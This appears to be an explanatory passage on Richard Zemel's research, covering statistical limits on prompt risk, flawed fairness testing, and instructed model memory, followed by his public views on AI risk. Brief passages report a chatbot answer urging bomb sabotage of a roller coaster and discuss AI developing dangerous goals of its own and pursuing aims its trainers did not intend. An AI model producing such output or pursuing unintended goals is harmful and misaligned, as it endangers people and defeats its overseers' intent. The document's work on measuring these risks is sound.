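The simplest measure of risk is the average loss, where each answer gets a loss between 0 (good) and 1 (bad). An average over test questions is only an estimate of the average in use, but Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off it is likely to be:

true average ≤ observed average + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With n = 1,000 test questions, an observed average of 0.05 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is √(3.00 / 2,000), or about 0.039, so the true average is at most about 0.089. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. Comparing several prompts widens the margin, because each prompt adds another chance that a low observed average is due to luck. With 20 prompts and the standard correction, which divides δ by 20, the upper limit on the true average rises to about 0.105.

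An average can hide rare, severe failures, so the method can also limit the loss at a chosen point in the distribution. Zollo and colleagues applied this to a chatbot with 20 candidate prompts and 3,500 test questions. They required, with 95% confidence, that 92.5% of answers score no more than 0.05 for toxicity. The prompt with the best helpfulness score failed this requirement, and its answer at the 92.5% point told a user to sabotage a roller coaster with a bomb. The model refused the same request when given the most helpful prompt that passed, which instructed it to focus on "spreading positivity, sharing knowledge, and being kind".

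The method can also limit how unequal losses are across users, including the difference between the median losses of two demographic groups. This makes it a fairness tool, but it can only reject prompts, not make a model fairer. If no prompt is good enough, it returns an empty set.

The guarantee assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as the questions the model receives in use. Zollo and colleagues tested a case where this assumption fails. They computed a limit on median toxicity from ordinary questions, then gave the model questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The median toxicity was 0.00083, above the limit of 0.00078. The excess was tiny, but the original guarantee did not restrict how large it could be.

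They also offer a correction for users who have a sample of the new questions but no scores for the answers. It estimates how much more common each kind of question is in the new setting, selects scored questions to match, and raises the limit to allow for errors in the estimates. The actual figure stayed below the corrected limit of 0.01541, which was almost 19 times as large. The correction assumes that the mix of questions has changed but the quality of the answer to any given question has not. There is no useful guarantee without any data from the new setting.

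This is a serious restriction, since *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes distribution shifts as almost impossible to avoid in most real settings. The guarantee also covers the population of users, not each individual, and it is only as good as the loss function. If a toxicity score misses a certain kind of insult, the limit will be valid for the score but won't account for those insults. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single model whose caution users can adjust without retraining it.

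### Fairness tests that miss discrimination

*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) centers on the problem of measuring the wrong quantity. Fairness measures such as equalized odds suit a model that approves or refuses people, but a language model might only write text that someone else uses to make a decision.

For the main experiment, the researchers generated 250 résumés for a social work job and made four copies of each that differed only in names and email addresses, chosen to be typical of White, Black, Asian or Hispanic applicants. Five language models summarised the résumés, and the researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, a common measure of how much a text overlaps with a reference text. Each model's scores differed by no more than 0.02 between groups, so all five looked fair. But when another language model acted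 as the hiring manager, the summaries by Llama-2-7B, the model with the best average score, led to an interview rate about 5% higher for White applicants than for Black or Hispanic ones. The gap was much smaller when Llama-2-7B wrote its summaries without seeing the names, which suggests that most of the bias came from the summaries.

A pair of summaries by a different model shows how this can happen. The summary for "Diego Hernandez" had a better ROUGE score than the one for "John Harris" (0.42 against 0.33), but it was 27% shorter and less positive, and only Harris got an interview. Measures designed for the task, such as tone, length and words suggesting emotional intelligence, would have led the employer to Gemma-2-2B, whose gap in interview rates was under 2%.

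Three further experiments showed that a fairness ranking can depend on how the testers set up the test:

- **The source of the attacks.** Seven language models each wrote 1,000 questions designed to provoke offensive answers about women. Across all seven sets, Llama3-8B looked like the worst of four chatbots, but with the questions by Mistral-7B it looked like the best.
- **The length of the conversation.** Gemma-2-9B seemed less discriminatory than Gemma-2-2B when the hostile question came first, but more so when it followed a few ordinary exchanges about mathematics or health.
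- **The user's settings.** At a low setting of one control in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, pictures of women from four ethnic groups had similar scores for sexual content. At higher settings, the score for Latina women rose far above the others.

A company could therefore pass a fairness test honestly and still discriminate, or keep changing the test until it passed. Zollo and colleagues propose using many tests that resemble actual use and publishing the details so that others can repeat them. They present their experiments as illustrations. The hiring manager was simulated and the summarising models were small, so the 5% gap is not an estimate of discrimination by real employers or current systems. The experiments do show that equal scores on a standard measure can occur alongside unequal outcomes.

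*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025), which Zemel co-authored with Hall, Subbiah and others, uses models that score fairness to guide a language model's decisions.

### Controlling what a model remembers

A system that keeps learning after release changes even if the world does not, so tests done before release may soon be out of date. To keep new training from overwriting old knowledge, developers often use replay, training again on stored examples, but this is not always safe. ML Anthology's *Zemel, Richard* lists a 2025 paper he co-wrote, *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting*.

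Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026), in *Tell Me What To Learn*, leave the trained model alone and put new information in a separate memory of fixed size. Their system, Generalized Neural Memory, receives an instruction in ordinary language with each document:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, I_t, D_t)

The new memory M_t depends on the old memory, the instruction I_t and the document D_t. Earlier systems of this kind applied the same rule to every document. With instructions, a clinic could tell an assistant to study old telephone calls to learn when nurses refer a patient to a doctor, but to ignore the outdated drug doses in them. Training rewards the system for answering questions about what it should have learned and for leaving its other answers unchanged.

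Bennett and colleagues tested it on false statements, such as one placing Angola in Antarctica, so that a "correct" answer could only have come from the new document. The instructions named a category of facts to learn, and the test categories had not appeared in training. The overall score combines how well the model learned those facts, ignored the others and kept related knowledge intact.

| System | Overall score | Learned what it should | Ignored what it should |
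|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Neural Memory | 84.1 | 95.8% | 77.4% |
| Written notes, all shown to the model | 74.5 | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| The original memory model | 38.7 | 81.8% | 19.2% |

Generalized Neural Memory had the best overall score, but a simpler system, in which a language model writes itself notes as instructed, was better at ignoring the facts it was supposed to ignore. Generalized Neural Memory failed to give the original answer for more than a fifth of those facts. For the clinic, that could mean some of the old doses still affect the system's answers.

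It did better with personal preferences. When instructed to remember a user's preferences on only one topic, in 6.1% of cases it chose the answer matching a preference it should have ignored, compared with 10.5% for the strongest competing system. Its advantage also lasted over sequences of more than 400 documents. When Bennett and colleagues prevented training from changing how the system writes to memory, nearly all the improvement disappeared. This suggests that the instructions affect what the system stores, not only what it looks up later.

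Bennett and colleagues built both benchmarks for this study because none existed. Most of the tests used clear instructions, and the study does not settle what the system should do when instructions are vague or contradictory, as might happen if two doctors at the clinic disagreed about which records to trust.

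## What Zemel has said in public about AI risk and responsible AI

Outside his research papers, Zemel has discussed the dangers of AI mostly in short interviews and talks between 2018 and 2026. He spoke mainly about fairness while at Toronto, and more about trust and how AI systems learn after moving to Columbia. He is not known to have said publicly whether AI could cause human extinction.

### Fairness in practice

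At the start of 2018, U of T News asked Zemel in an interview, *Where is AI headed in 2018?*, whether fairness in machine learning was a technical or an ethical issue. "It's both," he said. He said society has to define fairness, and researchers then have to turn the definition into mathematics that a system can learn from.

He said more about this division of labour later that year, at an event hosted by the consulting firm Accenture. His example was a judge who uses a program's estimate of whether a convict will reoffend. Ideally, he said, the program would report the probability accurately, but in practice the probabilities are often unreliable and "it's not clear how they should be used", according to IT World Canada's *Holding AI accountable*. He said Vector was not ready to issue standards and was developing metrics for how biased, fair or private a system is. After that, he said, "there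 has to be a public discussion" about how much bias is acceptable. The reporter adds that the right algorithm could then correct for whichever bias a user chose to eliminate, which is a more confident claim than any the article quotes from Zemel.

RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research arm, published an undated interview with Zemel from his time at Vector. "There is no single, universal measure for fairness," he said. He considered several measures equally valid, each with its own assumptions, and thought the field was moving towards "a panel of metrics". He said businesses were trying to build a dashboard to show how different decisions affect fairness in different ways.

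A panel shows where the measures disagree, but someone still has to choose between them. In the earlier loan example, demographic parity would favour the bad-faith lender, while equalized odds would favour the lender with perfect foresight. A company that designs its own dashboard could give the most weight to whichever figure makes it look best. The public discussion that Zemel called for in 2018 would guard against this, but a company may never hold one.

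He also distinguished equal treatment, in which banks would give everyone the same loan at the same rate, from equitable treatment, in which they would judge each applicant on relevant criteria, as transparently as possible. Banks can't ignore credit ratings or employment status, he said, but they can make sure that their criteria are fair and that they apply them equitably across all demographics. Making sure the criteria are fair is much harder than applying them equitably, since credit ratings may themselves reflect past unfairness.

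Zemel did not think machine learning researchers should settle such questions alone. One example he gave was the question of what defines a group, which he said teams of social scientists were trying to answer. The definition can change the result of a fairness test. A lender might approve women as often as men, and Black applicants as often as white ones, and still refuse Black women unusually often. He wanted social scientists to help put their concepts into practice, and developers to try to understand where their algorithms would be used.

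In 2021 Zemel was a general co-chair of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency that invited journalists, activists and artists as well as researchers. He said in the Vector Institute's *Co-led by Vector Research Director Richard Zemel* (2021) that open dialogue was "key to ensuring checks and balances are in place" so that models don't reinforce existing biases.

In the RBC Borealis interview, his "very basic advice" to companies was to "look to your data sets", because some of the biggest problems come from how people collected the data. He also said that researchers have trouble finding large public data sets with personal details, which leaves them with very small or very old ones. The LFR tests used both small and old data sets.

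Zemel hoped that larger data sets would become available, but said in the 2018 interview that people might hesitate to release personal details because of concerns about privacy and fairness. He also predicted that a phone might soon hold more information about its owner than any other person does.

He also told RBC Borealis that researchers had begun to study how a decision affects a person over time, not only whether it is fair when made. This matters for lending because a refusal can make it harder to build the credit history the next lender will ask for. None of the three fairness definitions described earlier accounts for these later effects.

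### Trust in AI systems

In a September 2023 interview with Columbia Engineering about ARNI, Zemel said of machine learning systems that "many people who use them currently trust them too much" and think whatever the computer tells them must be true. He wanted systems to be more transparent about the information behind their answers and "more open about their own confidence and limitations".

He made a similar point to Fox News in an interview about ARNI's new grant, saying that many AI systems "aren't very good at knowing when they're uncertain" and that "people aren't very good at that either". The second remark complicates passing hard cases to a person, who may be wrong and just as sure. His group's work on learning to defer partly avoids this problem by training the model on the person's actual errors rather than their confidence.

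The first remark complicates the call for openness. If a system reports 95% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, showing users that figure may make them trust it even more. Its developers would have to correct the estimate before displaying it. The statistical guarantees described earlier don't solve this, because they limit how often a system fails across many answers, but users can't rely on them to judge whether to believe a particular answer.

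In 2018 Zemel said that doctors and lawyers need systems that are easier to interpret and can explain their answers, because the stakes are high. This is more demanding than asking for a confidence score.

In the Columbia interview, Zemel also said ARNI was interested in whether AI systems' answers reflect particular cultural, political or social viewpoints, in the privacy of biological data, and in copyright questions about generative AI. It planned to work on these issues with Columbia's law school and libraries and with industrial partners. He did not say what the rules on any of them should be.

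Zemel had gone to Washington for a Capitol Hill showcase of all 25 AI institutes funded by the National Science Foundation. When the interviewer asked what he had told Congress, he joked, "Keep giving us money, please." The remark is not evidence of a position on AI regulation.

### How far AI has come

Zemel's early forecasts were mixed. In the 2018 interview he said that within six to 12 months digital assistants would "really understand what you're asking". ChatGPT, the first assistant many people would have described that way, came out almost five years later. When the interviewer asked about misconceptions, Zemel said people didn't realise that machine learning needs thousands of labelled examples. But in 2023 he told Fox News that new systems could learn a language task from "just an example or two", in some ways faster than people.

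In the Columbia interview, Zemel also worried about the supply of training data. He said that language models already used most of the text available on the internet and that "we will soon run out of fresh data". To keep making progress, he said, "we need a different paradigm".

AI has continued to improve. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Anthropic reported 41.3% for its latest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, that he had found with the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

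Whether Zemel was wrong depends on what counts as a different paradigm. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for correct answers, so it can improve without new human writing. That is a real change of method, but Zemel had a different one in mind. He hoped that within five years, by 2028, ARNI would help produce brain-inspired algorithms that generalise better from less data.

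In a lecture at Columbia on March 27, 2026, Zemel called continual learning "one of the hallmark problems in artificial intelligence" and said "we are still in the early stages of understanding intelligence itself". Young, who reported on the lecture, goes further, writing that the most advanced systems are "only scratching the surface". Her claim is hard to reconcile with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Zemel's quoted remark is about understanding, and people can build a system without understanding it. In the Zuckerman Institute's undated discussion *Neuroscience + Artificial Intelligence = NeuroAI*, he said that the latest systems had surprised even researchers, and that understanding of "what makes our new AI systems so powerful" was lagging.

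The recent results make it less clear how much continual learning matters in practice. A model can work on a long project by keeping notes, without any change to what it learned in training. In the memory tests described earlier, written notes did worse overall than the method Zemel's group proposed, but not on every measure. If notes are good enough for most jobs, the lack of continual learning may not hold AI back much, though it may remain a deep scientific problem.

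### Extinction risk

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which holds that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Zemel's name is not among the first several hundred on the published list, but the full list is longer. The first signatory was Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised Zemel's doctorate. Several of Zemel's former Toronto colleagues also signed, including Roger Grosse, David Duvenaud, Daniel Roy, Sheila McIlraith and Chris Maddison, as did Yannis Tsividis, an electrical engineer at Columbia.

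It is also unclear whether he signed any of the open letters on autonomous weapons. *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence* (Kerr, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) urged Canada's prime minister to support a ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Hinton, then Vector's chief scientific adviser, was one of its five authors, and more than 650 people signed it. McIlraith signed a similar international letter in 2015, according to Stop Killer Robots. It is unclear, too, whether Zemel signed the March 2023 letter, described by Brookings, that asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments.

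Even confirming that Zemel did not sign a letter would reveal little about his views. He might agree with its aim but dislike its wording, or nobody might have asked him to sign.

Besides doubting that extinction is likely, people who want to put present harms first argue that talk of a rogue superintelligence may itself do harm. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written after the 2023 statement, Lajoie, Sridhar and others say it may distract regulators and researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. They add that work on these problems can bring together people with different goals and also help to prevent longer-term disasters. If that is right, putting present harms first sacrifices little even if the extreme risks are real. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) also questions motives, arguing that a technology powerful enough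 to destroy humanity sounds worth an enormous investment. That may explain why some executives talk this way, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, and it is a poor explanation for retired academics such as Hinton.

Yoshua Bengio, another author of the weapons letter, makes the case for taking extreme risks seriously now. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, breaks the danger into steps and asks readers to supply their own probabilities:

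risk = P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D)

Here A means that people can build AI with superhuman abilities. B means that someone directs the AI to do harm, and C means that it develops dangerous goals of its own. Either could lead to disaster. D means that existing defences protect us. If a reader chooses 50% for A, 20% for B, 10% for C and 90% for D, the risk is 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.1, or 1.4%. To reduce it to one in 10,000 by changing only D, the reader would have to be about 99.93% sure that the defences would hold.

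The inputs are guesses, and experts' guesses differ widely. Hinton has put the chance of extinction within three decades at 10–20%, according to The Conversation, which asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk. Three said no. But Bengio's argument doesn't depend on a high probability. GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks* summarizes him as asking why we wouldn't proceed with great caution if there is even a small chance. He has also worked for years on the immediate harms of AI, and he told Obsolete that AI ethics versus AI safety is a false choice.

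Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how the argument reached a much wider public in September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a widely read post. Two of Zemel's colleagues responded in Columbia Engineering's *Columbia Experts Urge Calm Amid AI Panic* (2026). Suman Jana, a cybersecurity researcher, called recent extinction claims "highly speculative" and thought it more plausible that AI would make human conflict much worse through cyberattacks or malicious biological research. This scenario is close to route B in Bengio's formula, so Jana and Bengio may disagree less about the danger than about how bad it could get.

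Vishal Misra, the engineering school's vice dean of AI, said that AI agents "pursue only what the human behind them trained them to go after". Zemel's research gives a reason to doubt this. The pneumonia program described earlier learned to identify the hospital, which nobody had trained it to do. This shows that a model can learn something different from what its trainers intended, though it doesn't show that AI systems have wills of their own.

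Nearly all the harms Zemel names in his interviews are present ones, such as bias, loss of privacy and misplaced trust, but he has not said that these matter more than extreme risks. Some of his other remarks would help Bengio's side, because it is harder to be 99.93% sure of any defence if researchers don't know why their systems are so powerful and the systems can't detect their own uncertainty.

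In 2018, Zemel proposed developing metrics first and then holding a public discussion about acceptable levels. This is harder to do for extinction than for bias. People can count biased decisions from records, but researchers would have to assess the risk of extinction beforehand by measuring warning signs, such as how often models pursue goals their trainers did not intend. They would then have to argue about how much those signs reveal about the risk.
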